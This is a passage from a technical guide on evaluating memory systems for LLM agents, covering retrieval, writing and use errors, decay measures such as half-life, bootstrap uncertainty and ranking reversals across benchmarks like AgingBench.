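| Condition | Where the material comes from | What selects it |
|---|---|---|
| P1: as deployed | The system's own store | The system's own search |
| P2: perfect retrieval | The system's own store | The evaluator's program |
| P3: original evidence | The original conversation | The evaluator's program |

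For P2, the program finds every stored item that contains the gold answer or a competitor and gives these items to the reader, whatever the reader searches for. For P3, it gives the reader the original rounds that state those values. The program can find them because the fact graph lists the gold answer and its competitors. It includes the competitors, without marking them as wrong, because a reader that saw only the gold answer could hardly choose a different one.

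| Memory system | ZephyrBank in view under P1 | First condition with a correct answer | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Yes | P2 | Retrieval |
| LightMem | Yes | P2 | Retrieval |
| MemoryOS | No | P2 | Retrieval |
| Mem0 | No | P3 | Writing |
| Summarize | No | P3 | Writing |
| Consolidating | No | P3 | Writing |

Better retrieval fixed three of the failures, and only supplying the original evidence fixed the other three. Mem0's error counts as a writing failure, even though its store contained the name "ZephyrBank", because the reader still answered "StarlingBank" when given all the relevant items.

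The first two rows are also evidence against the common practice of attributing an error to the reader whenever the right answer was in its context. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya labelled errors on 500 LongMemEval questions and concluded that those where the answer was already in the context are hard to fix with better retrieval. Naive RAG made an error of this kind, but better retrieval fixed it by adding the messages that showed which app belonged to whom.

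A stage label identifies one repair that works, but others might work too. Naive RAG stores each round separately, so it stored CoinWatch's name apart from its bank. Storing neighbouring rounds together, a change to the writing stage, might also have fixed the answer.

### From accuracies to stage errors

Over many probes, the three conditions give three accuracies. The differences between them are the stage errors:

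$$\text{read error} = P2 - P1, \qquad \text{write error} = P3 - P2, \qquad \text{use error} = 1 - P3$$

Moving from P1 to P2 changes only the retrieval, so any gain measures the error due to retrieval. Moving from P2 to P3 replaces the system's records with the original conversation, so the gain measures the error due to missing or garbled information in the records. Any error that remains under P3 comes from the reader. These three errors add up to $1 - P1$, the deployed system's total error, because P2 and P3 cancel in the sum.

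A hypothetical system answers 55 of 100 probes correctly with its own retrieval, 80 with perfect retrieval, and 97 when given the original evidence. Its read error is therefore 0.25, its write error 0.17 and its use error 0.03. Read errors account for 25 of its 45 wrong answers, so an engineer would start with retrieval.

"Write error" covers everything that happened to a record before the checkpoint, including later rewriting and deletion. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) count updates as a separate stage in *MemDoctor*. They studied a memory for conversations with text and images, and replaced each stage's output with a correct one to see whether the answer recovered. This traced 394 of 467 failures to a stage. Of those 394, 34 percent began in retrieval, 18 percent in the first writing, 10 percent in an update and 38 percent in answering. The other 73 couldn't be traced to any stage,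 so an evaluator should expect to leave some failures unassigned.

The extra conditions take little extra compute after the main run because they reuse the archived stores. Zhu and colleagues ran them only at sessions 8 and 50. With about 23 probes on each of 18 timelines, P2 and P3 add roughly 1,650 answers per memory system across the two sessions, most from short prompts.

Naive RAG is a check on the method itself. It stores every original round, so its write error should be zero. If it isn't, the program that selects the evidence is probably missing something.

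### Why the order matters

On some questions, memory fails at two stages. Suppose a summary dropped the user's library number, and the search would have missed it anyway. Perfect retrieval wouldn't correct the answer, because the number is no longer in memory, but giving the agent the original evidence would. The failure therefore counts as a write error.

Replacing writing first would give a different result. Suppose the invented system also has an accuracy of 0.60 when it runs its own search on perfect records. In that order, the write error is only 0.05 and the read error is 0.37. If the questions that better search alone would fix don't overlap with those that better records alone would fix, then 25 in 100 need only better search, 5 need only better records and 12 need both. AgingBench's order counts those 12 as write errors, so its write error measures the gain from better writing once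 retrieval is perfect. An engineer who improved the writing first would gain only 5 points, because the other 12 questions also need better search.

Testing every combination of writing and retrieval methods avoids this problem. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tested on LoCoMo all nine pairings of three ways of writing memories and three ways of retrieving them. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1 to 77.2 percent across the retrieval methods but varied by only 3 to 8 points across the writing methods. Unprocessed chunks of conversation did at least as well as extracted facts and summaries.

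That result compares existing methods, so it doesn't show how far either stage is from perfect. It may also depend on history length. Spencer argues that short histories like LoCoMo's shrink the differences between ways of writing to memory, which matter more once a memory has to discard things. AgingBench's summaries lose most of their facts by session 50, which is consistent with that argument.

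### Negative errors and missing steps

A stage error can be negative. Perfect retrieval returns every competitor in the store, so if the reader's own search had happened to return only the right number, the reader now has to pick it out from a dozen. The write error can also be negative if a clear note such as "User's library membership number: 46912" is easier to use than the long request it came from. Zhu and colleagues compute a 95 percent interval over timelines for each error. If the whole interval is below zero, they report an anomaly instead of the size of the error.

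An evaluator may be tempted to save money by running P2 only on the probes that failed under P1. That would hide these cases. If $n_{+}$ probes change from wrong to right and $n_{-}$ change from right to wrong, out of $n$, then

$$P2 - P1 = \frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{n}$$

Rerunning only the failures leaves out $n_{-}$, which overstates the read error, and counts lucky second attempts as repairs. In a later experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 267 answers became wrong after the researchers planted an error in the memory, but 55 of those changed by chance or also became wrong when nothing false was planted. The stage assigned to any single answer, including those in the StarlingBank table, is therefore less certain than a rate over many probes.

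Memories that go into the prompt whole, such as Summarize and the notebook, have no search to replace. Zhu and colleagues skip P2 for these and measure $P3 - P1$, which combines reading and writing. They then separate the two by checking whether the memory text contains the gold answer. If it does, the failure counts as a read error, and if not, as a write error. Under this rule, the notebook's first wrong answers about VelvetEssence would count as read errors, even though the problem began with a badly written note.

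### Clean evidence flatters the reader

Under P3 the reader gets a short, tidy set of statements. A deployed agent's context also contains whatever else the search returned or the memory held. To measure the difference, Zhu and colleagues added a condition that mixes the original evidence into the material the reader had under P1. The table compares the use errors.

| Memory system | Clean evidence, session 50 | Real context, session 8 | Real context, session 50 |
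|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Self-managed | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| LightMem | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Summarize | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Consolidating | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Mem0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

At session 50, Mem0's reader fails on 2 percent of probes when given clean evidence and on 20 percent when the same evidence appears in its real context. The 18-point difference comes from the surrounding material. The three-condition method counts these failures as read and write errors, because P2 and P3 remove the clutter at the same time as they supply the answer. For Mem0, the engineer may therefore have to remove misleading records, such as a line about StarlingBank with no subject, as well as get the right record to the reader.

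Naive RAG's use error doesn't rise. Its context consists of original rounds, which apparently lead to fewer reader errors than extracted or rewritten notes do.

A further condition, in which the reader gets only the statements with the right value, splits the use error. Any mistakes that remain can't come from choosing between values. Few remain when probes ask for a name or number, but on tasks they can include mistakes that have nothing to do with memory. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), agents that received exactly the memories they needed answered nearly all direct questions correctly, but on tasks involving tools and documents they gained considerably more when they also received an outline of the steps.

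### Asking the agent what it knows

AgingBench's method requires access to the memory store, which many commercial products don't allow. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses failures using only questions. A language model plays a user whose circumstances change over ten or more periods. After each period, the agent answers multiple-choice requests for advice that each depend on two or three facts about the user. The evaluator also asks the agent to state those facts.

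A wrong piece of advice then gets one of three labels:

- **Utilization failure:** the agent can state all the relevant facts but still gives the wrong advice.
- **Write failure:** it can't state a fact, and couldn't do so at the check nearest to when the user revealed it.
- **Read failure:** it could state the fact at that earlier check but no longer can.

These names don't mean the same as AgingBench's, so comparing the two benchmarks requires comparing their definitions first. If a summary records a fact and drops it ten sessions later, AgingBench counts a write error, while Cheng and colleagues count a read failure. One of their agents keeps its whole memory in the prompt and never searches it, yet its read failure rate is 0.24, compared with 0.29 for writing and 0.12 for utilization. Cheng and colleagues attribute such read failures to information lost in compression.

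Write and read failures both rose as the conversations grew longer, while utilization failures fell slightly. Utilization failures fell because more facts were lost at the write or read stage, before the agent could fail to use them, and not because the readers had improved.

A harder problem is that asking about a fact directly can make it easier to find. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) tests agents on questions whose answers have to be worked out from several records. One question is how many of Vera's business trips went outside her home country, which requires knowing the country of each city she visited. An agent might correctly name Corby's country when asked directly, but never look it up while counting the trips.

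Gao and colleagues therefore ask about each intermediate fact twice. The first time, the reader sees only what the system fetched for the original question. The second time, the system can search again for the fact itself. In most of the failures they diagnosed, across four memory systems and two plain search methods, the system failed on the first attempt and succeeded on the second. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, these would count as utilization failures, although the search caused them.

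Gao and colleagues point out that even when a system gets both an intermediate fact and the final answer wrong, the first error may not have caused the second. To test for a causal link, they rebuilt the answer from the system's own replies about the intermediate facts. This raised accuracy by up to 30 points, which is good evidence that failing to gather the facts had caused many of the errors.

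*Know It, Act on It* (2026) resolves the same ambiguity another way, using 722 cases in which an agent with Mem0 could state a user's preference but didn't act on it. The agent is first given the original piece of conversation. If it then acts on the preference, the search had failed. If it doesn't, it is given the preference in plain words, such as "the user has a pollen allergy". If it acts on the preference now, it had failed to understand the conversation, and if it still doesn't, it can't apply what it has been told. An evaluator with no access to the memory store can also run this test, since both pieces of text come from the history.

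### Auditing the store

Cheng and colleagues infer what the memory contains from the agent's replies, while Spencer reads the memory directly. A language model checked each stored memory against the list of planned facts and marked every fact as correct, distorted or absent. Spencer ran 66 of these audits, covering 11 users, three repeated runs and two ways of writing to memory. A two-stage writer recorded 84.5 percent of facts correctly, with 4.0 errors per audit, compared with 74.6 percent and 8.5 errors for a writer that extracted everything in a single call.

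Spencer then matched the facts to questions that depended on them. Across 1,092 cases, the agent failed 24.2 percent of the time when the record was distorted or absent and 1.6 percent of the time when it was correct. Badly recorded facts were involved in 79 percent of all the failures.

The gap is large, but it is an association and doesn't show that recording errors cause wrong answers. Some facts, such as a date that moved twice, are harder both to record and to answer questions about, so difficulty could produce both errors. The same model also did the audits and judged the answers, so it could have misread the same phrasing both times. The two writers processed different amounts of text, and each fed a different kind of store. The difference in stores can't explain the whole gap, because the gap also appeared within each way of writing. Spencer suggests settling the question by pairing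 every writer with every store at equal cost.

The agent still correctly answered about three quarters of the questions that depended on bad records. Some of those records may have been only slightly distorted, and others may have had a correct duplicate elsewhere. Auditing the records alone would therefore overstate how often users get a wrong answer.

### Planting a known error

Damaging a good record directly tests whether bad records cause wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues started with questions that their system answered correctly. They replaced the fact in the relevant record with a plausible wrong value, or removed it, then replayed the rest of the conversation and asked again. In a control run, they only reordered the record's sentences, to separate the effect of the error from the random variation that any replay introduces.

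Wrong values caused failures in 45 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent in the control, and missing facts caused them in 28 percent, compared with 3 percent. Errors in writing to memory can therefore cause wrong answers, at least in this system. A wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when one did. Such support may also explain why so many of Spencer's badly written facts did no harm.

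The experiment also suggests caution about letting an agent diagnose itself. When a planted wrong value led to a wrong answer, the agent quoted the altered record in 97 percent of cases. Everything looked consistent, and when the agent checked its work, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of these cases. After the researchers told it its answer was wrong, it mostly blamed the answering stage.

### Tracing the faulty operation

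Stage errors can show that writing is the problem but not which write caused it. For example, someone had to find the single update in which the notebook deleted 86 notes. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to automate this search in *MemTrace*, which is separate from the benchmark of the same name by Long and colleagues. They add code to a memory system that logs every operation with its inputs and outputs, producing a graph of how each piece of information moved. An agent then follows the graph from the original messages towards the wrong answer, looking for the earliest operation that went wrong and caused that answer.

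An operation is decisive if correcting it would have produced the right answer, assuming every later step worked perfectly. Deng, Zhong and colleagues don't rerun the system to check this. A rerun would take a lot of computation over a long history, and a later step might still fail after the correction. The diagnosis is therefore a judgement based on a log, whereas P2 and P3 measure what happens when the material changes.

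Those judgements are often wrong. On 160 hand-labelled failures, the best accuracy with GPT-5.4 was 54 percent for identifying the type of error and 46 percent for identifying the exact operation. Each diagnosis used 0.3 to 1.9 million tokens on average, depending on the method. Newer models may do better. A generated history should also help, because the evaluator already knows which messages contain the evidence. When the tracing agent received those messages and a short description of the memory system, its accuracy on the exact operation rose from 44 to 58 percent on a subset that excluded long-context memories.

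Even an imperfect trace can guide a repair. For Mem0, tracing showed that extraction tended to keep general information about the user while dropping details, and that some updates changed a memory's date but not its content. Deng, Zhong and colleagues then had a program rewrite only the prompts for the operations that the traces had linked to failures. After three rounds, Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1 to 66.7 percent. When the program rewrote prompts without the traces, the score fell to 44.7 percent.

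## Choosing headline measures and comparing systems

Stage errors help an engineer repair one memory system, but choosing between systems takes only a few measures. A good short report contains the aging curve, the accuracy at the last checkpoint, the four losses side by side, and the share of errors that the agent stated confidently. Each of these can look misleadingly good, so each needs a second measure to check it.

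| Headline measure | Report it with |
|---|---|
| Aging curve | The curve for each timeline, as well as the average |
| Final accuracy | Accuracy at the first checkpoint |
| Compression loss | The part already missing at the first checkpoint |
| Crowding drop | The number of facts still in the store |
| Stale rate | Accuracy on the same probes |
| Event loss | The share of facts in the store just before the event |
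| Share of errors stated confidently | The share of all answers that were confidently wrong |

### How each measure misleads on its own

A memory that has forgotten everything has a stale rate of zero, so a low stale rate like Consolidating's needs checking against accuracy. Compression loss can also mislead, because a memory that keeps every fact has none but can still suffer from crowding. With gpt-4o-mini, A-Mem lost no facts but had the largest crowding drop of AgingBench's ten memory systems.

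The crowding drop is the least stable of the four. It excludes facts that have disappeared, and with gpt-4o-mini, Consolidating had lost 88 percent of its facts. Its crowding drop was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for Naive RAG, which suggests that it coped better with similar memories, but at session 50 the agent answered only 7 percent of fact probes correctly with Consolidating and 58 percent with Naive RAG. About one fact in eight survived per timeline, so a timeline's accuracy on surviving facts was usually either 0 or 1. Zhu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.38 for Consolidating's crowding drop, twice that of Naive RAG. The 95 percent interval runs from about -0.03 to 0.35, so it is unclear whether crowding affected Consolidating at all.

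The surviving facts may also be the easier ones, and the crowding drop can't be calculated for a timeline where no facts survive. An evaluator can avoid the second problem by pooling the surviving facts from all timelines before calculating accuracy.

Final accuracy doesn't show whether a system declined or was always poor. With gpt-4o-mini, full context fell from 93 percent at session 8 to 8 percent at the end, while the self-managed notebook fell from 48 percent to 19 percent. Full context would be the better choice for someone whose histories stay short, despite its lower final score.

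Comparing systems by the share of their errors stated confidently can also lead to the wrong choice, because this measure describes only how an agent fails. Spencer's most accurate memory system, a layered design that combines a graph of facts with dated records and a short summary, did worse by this measure than vector search. But it made only 132 errors in 972 answers, while vector search made 263. The share of all answers that were confidently wrong, which measures how often a user is misled, was 12.8 percent for the layered system and 17.0 percent for vector search. Under the stricter second judge, these shares were almost equal, at 23.6 and 23.9 percent, although the layered system was still much less likely to admit ignorance when it was wrong.

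### Combining the losses into one score

A single score makes systems easy to rank, and the obvious candidate is the average of the four losses. The table shows this average for five systems with gpt-4o-mini.

| Memory system | Compression loss | Crowding drop | Stale rate | Event loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.200 |
| Naive RAG | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.235 |
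| Self-managed | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.50 | -0.21 | 0.305 |
| MemoryOS | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.305 |
| Consolidating | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.325 |

The notebook and MemoryOS both average 0.305, though the notebook lost three quarters of its facts, while MemoryOS lost none but nearly always gave outdated values. The notebook's average is this low only because its event loss is negative. It kept more facts after a better model took over the writing, so starting with a poor writer improved its average. Without event loss, the notebook averages 0.48 and MemoryOS 0.41.

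The four losses also have different denominators, so their average isn't a proportion of any single set of cases. Equal weights are a choice, and other weights can change the ranking. With gpt-6-luna, MemoryOS has a slightly lower total loss than Consolidating (1.07 against 1.17), but counting the stale rate twice reverses the order (1.92 against 1.21).

Zhu and colleagues conclude from such reversals that no memory system dominates. This is true across the whole table, but less clearly so among the best systems. With gpt-6-luna, SimpleMem and the notebook have the lowest average losses (0.05 and 0.09), and both are close to the best on nearly every loss. The same two lead with Claude Haiku 5.5. A combined score would have correctly identified them. Some of the reversals are also tiny, such as consolidating's stale rate of 0.04 against the notebook's 0.06, a difference of one outdated answer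 (two against three).

*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a single score to evaluate a different kind of memory, one that stores lessons from past tasks. Its framework, SeqMem-Eval, gives a model a fixed sequence of tasks and updates the memory after each one. It measures accuracy during the sequence, accuracy on unseen tasks, the effect of later updates on earlier tasks, forgetting, and cost.

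Two methods can have the same final accuracy but different histories. On 132 programming tasks with the model MiniMax-M2.7, a method that retrieves similar past tasks and a method that stores workflows both scored 95.5 percent. The retrieval method's running average rose 18.5 points from its lowest level and ended at its peak, while the workflow method's ended 4.6 points below its peak. This difference is weak evidence that one memory was learning and the other degrading, because each method made only six errors. The retrieval method's low came a tenth of the way through, which is consistent with three errors in the first 13 tasks. A few errors can move a running average a lot when it covers so few tasks.

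The tests on unseen tasks are closer to an aging curve, because they repeat the same questions as the memory changes. On simulated household tasks with Qwen3-8B, the memory system G-Memory finished at 70.8 percent, but its fitted trend fell by 9 points over the sequence. ExpeL-MT, which writes rules from repeated attempts, finished at 62.5 percent, with a trend that rose by 22 points. The model with no memory scored 75.0 percent, higher than both. The comparison between the two memory systems is a better example of how a final score can hide the trend, though their final scores differ by only two of 24 tasks.

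Dong and colleagues advise against a universal score. They suggest first keeping only the Pareto-competitive systems, then using the detailed measures to choose among them. A system is Pareto competitive if no other system is at least as good on every main measure and better on at least one. On the four losses with gpt-6-luna, the first step leaves SimpleMem, the notebook and Consolidating. It removes AgingBench's other seven systems because SimpleMem does at least as well as each of them on all four losses.

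Consolidating stays on that shortlist because of its stale rate, even though the agent using it answered only 2 percent of fact probes correctly at session 50. Adding more measures can't remove it, since a system that is best on any one measure always stays on the list. The evaluator therefore needs to set a minimum final accuracy before applying the rule. Cost can then help decide between the remaining two systems. One run over the 18 timelines cost $3.30 with the notebook and $8.50 with SimpleMem.

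A combined score makes sense when an operator knows what users ask and how much harm each kind of error does. If 70 percent of questions concern stable facts and 30 percent concern things that change, the weighted average of the two accuracies is the share of questions the agent will get right. That score applies only to that operator's product. *From Recall to Forgetting* gives a reason not to borrow someone else's weights, since it found that memory agents did best at remembering, plain language models stayed competitive at recommending, and both did poorly at reasoning.

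### Four ways to summarize a curve

An aging curve with ten checkpoints is easy to plot but awkward to compare across many systems. Four summaries are common:

- **Total drop:** accuracy at the first checkpoint minus accuracy at the last.
- **Slope:** the change per session along the straight line that fits all the checkpoints best.
- **Area:** the average height of the curve over the whole period.
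- **Half-life:** the number of sessions until accuracy falls to half its starting level.

If $a(c)$ is accuracy at checkpoint $c$, the area is

$$\frac{1}{c_K-c_1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{a(c_k)+a(c_{k+1})}{2}\,(c_{k+1}-c_k)$$

The formula weights each stretch by its length, because AgingBench's early checkpoints are closer together than its later ones.

Total drop and half-life can rank systems in opposite orders. The half-lives below assume exponential decay between sessions 8 and 50.

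| Memory system and model | Session 8 | Session 50 | Total drop | Half-life in sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG, gpt-6-luna | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 62 |
| Naive RAG, gpt-4o-mini | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 59 |
| Self-managed, gpt-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 31 |
| Consolidating, gpt-5.6-luna | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 11 |
| Consolidating, gpt-6-luna | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 9 |

Total drop can favor a system that starts with lower accuracy. The notebook with gpt-4o-mini lost fewer points than Naive RAG because it started lower, but its half-life is about half as long. The two Consolidating rows show the same effect: gpt-6-luna has a drop 25 points smaller than gpt-5.6-luna, even though its final accuracy is lower.

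### What a half-life of 62 sessions assumes

Exponential decay means that accuracy falls by the same proportion every session:

$$a(t) = a_0\,2^{-t/h}$$

Here $t$ is the number of sessions since the first checkpoint and $h$ is the half-life. For Naive RAG with gpt-6-luna, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.62 over 42 sessions, so

$$h = \frac{42\,\ln 2}{\ln(0.99/0.62)} \approx 62$$

The data need not follow that shape. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tests an agent with a nightly memory limit that roughly follows a power law, chosen because such curves describe human forgetting. A power law falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The table shows a straight line, an exponential and a power law that pass through the same two points. The power law uses the session number as its time variable.

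| Shape | Half-life in sessions | Predicted accuracy at session 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 56 | 0 |
| Exponential | 62 | 0.12 |
| Power law | 113 | 0.44 |

Intermediate checkpoints can help choose a decay curve, but only if the curves differ enough there. At session 29, the power law predicts 0.71, the exponential 0.78 and the line 0.81. Eighteen timelines might rule out the power law, but they couldn't distinguish the exponential from the line. Even if the decay is exponential, uncertainty about the drop means the half-life could be anywhere from about 49 to 82 sessions.

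*ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines half-life without assuming a shape for the curve. Half-life is the first point where the lightly smoothed curve reaches half its starting level, interpolated between checkpoints. The benchmark tests facts written into a model's weights, but the definition works for any curve. Naive RAG never fell to half its starting level in 50 sessions, so by this definition its half-life is "more than 42 sessions". That is the safer figure to publish, but an evaluator who needs the actual half-life has to run a longer history.

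Gu and colleagues also define a decay measure, the average change in accuracy from each age to the next. The intermediate values cancel when these changes are added, so the measure equals the total drop in accuracy from the first age to the last, divided by the number of steps.

Measuring decline from a system's best checkpoint can overstate forgetting, because the best result may include lucky answers. Dong and colleagues' forgetting score has this bias, since it subtracts the latest result on each task from the best one so far. Suppose a reader answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time, at random, from a memory that never changes. With two checkpoints the expected forgetting score is $1-0.2^2-0.8 = 0.16$, and with four it is 0.20. Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with random sampling and found that forgetting generally rose over longer spans, so some of that rise could be chance.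 A drop measured from a fixed first checkpoint doesn't have this bias.

### When a memory disappears all at once

Exponential decay also assumes that every surviving fact has the same chance of being lost in every session. But a single update after session 24 deleted almost all the notes in the notebook that lost VelvetEssence.

Suppose such an agent scores 90 percent up to session 24, then falls to 30 percent and stays there. An exponential through the two endpoints has a half-life of about 27 sessions. It puts accuracy at session 20 at 66 percent, when it was 90. It also predicts about 15 percent by session 77, when accuracy will still be 30 percent without a second purge and perhaps near zero with one. The useful measure for this agent is how often its model purges the notebook, which can't be determined from a half-life.

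The total drop doesn't show when the decline happened either. A fall from 0.99 to 0.62 is a drop of 0.37 whether it happens just after session 8 or just before session 50, but a user of the agent that failed early would have had wrong answers for months longer. The area under the curve does distinguish the two cases. It is roughly 0.62 for the early fall and 0.99 for the late one, compared with about 0.81 for a steady decline.

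Averaging also hides purges. Suppose many agents each remember everything until an update wipes the store, and the chance of a wipe is the same small value in every session. Their average accuracy follows an exponential curve almost perfectly, although no single agent declines gradually. A half-life of 62 sessions would then mean half the agents had lost everything by session 62. This is the reason to plot each timeline's curve along with the average.

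A flat accuracy curve can also hide changes. An agent might answer four of eight facts correctly at two consecutive checkpoints, but a different four each time. Gu and colleagues measure this with temporal consistency, the share of correct answers that are still correct at the next checkpoint. In this example it would be zero, even though accuracy stayed at 50%. The measure ignores questions the agent never got right, so a poor system can score highly, and it is undefined if there were no correct answers to begin with.

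### The timeline as the unit of uncertainty

With gpt-4o-mini, Naive RAG's crowding drop was 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.19 over 18 timelines. The standard error is $0.19/\sqrt{18} = 0.045$, and the 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side, which gives 0.37 ± 0.09.

The calculation treats each timeline as one unit, despite its eight fact probes, because questions about the same history aren't independent. A single bad rewrite can remove several facts together. Counting all 144 questions separately would make little difference for Naive RAG, giving about ± 0.08. For Summarize with gpt-4o-mini, it would lower the standard error of the 0.88 compression loss from 0.059 to 0.027. That would be too low, because the facts disappear in groups and the 144 provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. Asking each question at ten checkpoints doesn't add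 independent evidence either.

The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula, which helps with measures such as half-life or a pooled crowding drop:

1. Draw 18 timelines at random from the 18, allowing repeats. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the questions and checkpoints of each drawn timeline together, and recalculate the measure.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
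4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

Zhu and colleagues use this method for their stage errors. It treats timelines as independent, so AgingBench's shared base conversations probably make the intervals a little too narrow. The intervals also don't account for anything all the timelines share, such as how the generator phrases an update. A narrow interval means new timelines from the same generator would give a similar result.

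Pairing can make comparisons between memory systems more precise, as it does for comparisons between arms. The evaluator takes the difference between the two systems' scores on each timeline, then averages those differences. In Spencer's results for six users after nine weeks, the layered system beat full history by 3.7, 7.4, 5.6, 7.4 and 3.7 points for five users and trailed by 1.9 points for the sixth. The average difference is 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give a standard error of about 3.7.

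Pairing can't remove an error that affects the two systems differently. When the second judge marked the same 324 answers, it scored 272 correct for full history and 260 for the layered system, reversing the first judge's ranking. That reversal is larger than the sampling error that pairing had reduced.

### Spencer's ranking reversal

Spencer's study also has the clearest example of a ranking that changes as the history grows. Spencer asked 108 questions for six invented users at weeks 3, 6 and 9 and did every run three times, giving 324 answers per system at each checkpoint.

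The two main systems in the result handle growth in opposite ways. The curated map is a short document with a fixed size limit, edited by a language model that removes material when it is full. The graph stores facts as typed links between people and things, has no size limit, and supplies the part that matches the question.

| System | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
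| Graph | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Layered system | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Vector search | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Full history | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

The map led the graph by 17 answers at week 3 but trailed it by 39 at week 9, so a test covering only three weeks of history would have favored the map.

According to Spencer, this is because the map discards old material. On questions about the earliest events, the map's accuracy fell from 96.3 to 72.2 percent, while the graph's rose from 94.4 to 100 percent. Full history answered 160 of 162 such questions correctly over the three checkpoints, so a longer history alone didn't make the early facts unanswerable. Vector search discards nothing, but its accuracy still fell from 88.9 to 70.4 percent on the same questions. Spencer attributes this drop to newer records that resemble the old ones.

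The early questions, which make up 54 of the 324 answers at each checkpoint, account for only part of the reversal. On these questions, the map lost 13 correct answers and the graph gained three, a swing of 16 out of the total 56. The other 40 came from the remaining questions, where the map gained four correct answers and the graph gained 44. Discarding old material explains why the map declined, but not why the graph improved so much.

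Some of that improvement may come from the questions. Full history can't forget, yet its accuracy rose by 6.5 points from week 3 to week 9, which suggests that the later questions were easier or better supported by the text. Relative to full history, the map went from 1.2 points behind to 10.5 behind, and the graph went from 6.5 behind to 1.5 ahead. By this measure the map declined by 9.3 points, compared with a 2.8-point fall in its own accuracy. The adjustment assumes that easier questions help every system equally.

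### Testing whether the ranking really changed

Showing that the map led significantly at week 3 and the graph at week 9 isn't a direct test of change. Spencer tests the interaction, which is the change in the gap between the systems:

$$I = (\text{graph}-\text{map})_{\text{week 9}} - (\text{graph}-\text{map})_{\text{week 3}}$$

For the six users, $I$ was 37.0, 16.7, 9.3, 0.0, 20.4 and 20.4 points, an average of 17.3. A bootstrap over users gives an interval from 8.3 to 26.2.

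With only six users, Spencer also ran a sign-flip test. If the length of the history made no difference, each user's value would be as likely to be negative as positive. Six users allow $2^6 = 64$ combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of these whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Four combinations qualify, because the five nonzero values must all have the same sign, while the sixth value is exactly zero and can take either sign. This gives $p = 4/64 = 0.063$.

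When the second judge marked the same answers, all six values were positive, averaging 24.1 points. Only two of the 64 combinations are as extreme, so $p = 2/64 = 0.031$. The two judges' results are not independent confirmations, because both judges marked the same answers. The p-value halved because one user's value changed from 0.0 to 13.0. With six users, 0.031 is the lowest p-value the test can produce, however large the effect. Ten users whose values all had the same sign would give 0.002.

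The reversal is therefore likely to be real for these users and systems, and the agreement between two quite different judges strengthens the evidence. It is less clear how widely the reversal applies. The six users come from only two of the generator's three personality types, four from one and two from the other, and users of the same type share an outline of facts about their work. Repeating each run three times reduces the effect of randomness in the models but doesn't add new histories. The results also depend on a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered every question.

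The histories are also short. Nine weeks come to roughly 5,000 tokens, about as much as two sessions in AgingBench, and the map gives its reader about 1,200 tokens per question. The map fell behind when the history outgrew that budget, so a larger budget would probably delay the reversal. The week of the reversal depends on Spencer's settings, but any comparison of systems should use histories as long as those users will actually have.

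Full history was still competitive with the layered system at week 9, as neither won under both judges. The layered system read about half as many tokens per question, and its token count grew more slowly. That saving is small at 5,000 tokens but would matter at AgingBench's 122,000.

A score averaged over all checkpoints would hide a reversal in which system leads. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explicitly avoids that average. It compares text memories with a memory stored in a small set of extra model weights for each user. On questions asked straight after the relevant session, the weight memory scored 59.9 percent and a retrieval system 47.8 percent, and the weight memory was ahead for all eight users. When the questions were repeated 20 to 80 sessions later, the weight memory's score gradually fell, while the retrieval system's barely changed.

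The repeated questions outnumbered the original ones by about two to one, so a pooled average would have depended on that ratio as much as on the systems. Suppose one system scores 60 percent on fresh questions and 40 on old ones, and another scores 48 and 46. With one fresh question for every two old ones, both average 46.7 percent. The first system would score higher than the second if the share of fresh questions rose, and lower if it fell. Fang and colleagues therefore report a separate result for each age.

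## Whether probe scores predict performance on real tasks

All the headline measures come from direct questions, but people seldom ask an assistant "Who is my current nutritionist?" They are more likely to say "Draft an email to my nutritionist" and expect the agent to know the name. A direct question identifies the fact to look up, but with the email, the agent has to notice while writing that it needs a name. *DolphinBench* (2026), a task-based memory benchmark, describes this as having to "know to remember".

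### Turning a question into a task

Zhu and colleagues ask the same AgingBench probes in both forms. For the nutritionist, the task is to draft an email about adding more allergen-free snacks to next month's meal plan. The history and the gold answer stay the same. The reader writes the whole email, and a program checks whether the email names Zorbina. A placeholder such as "[name]" doesn't count, and if the gold answer is a set, the reply must name every member.

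A task could be harder just because its wording is unclear. To rule this out, Zhu and colleagues showed a reader every relevant round of the history and kept a task only if the reader then gave the gold answer. Some probes have no task version, so a fair comparison uses only the probes that have one.

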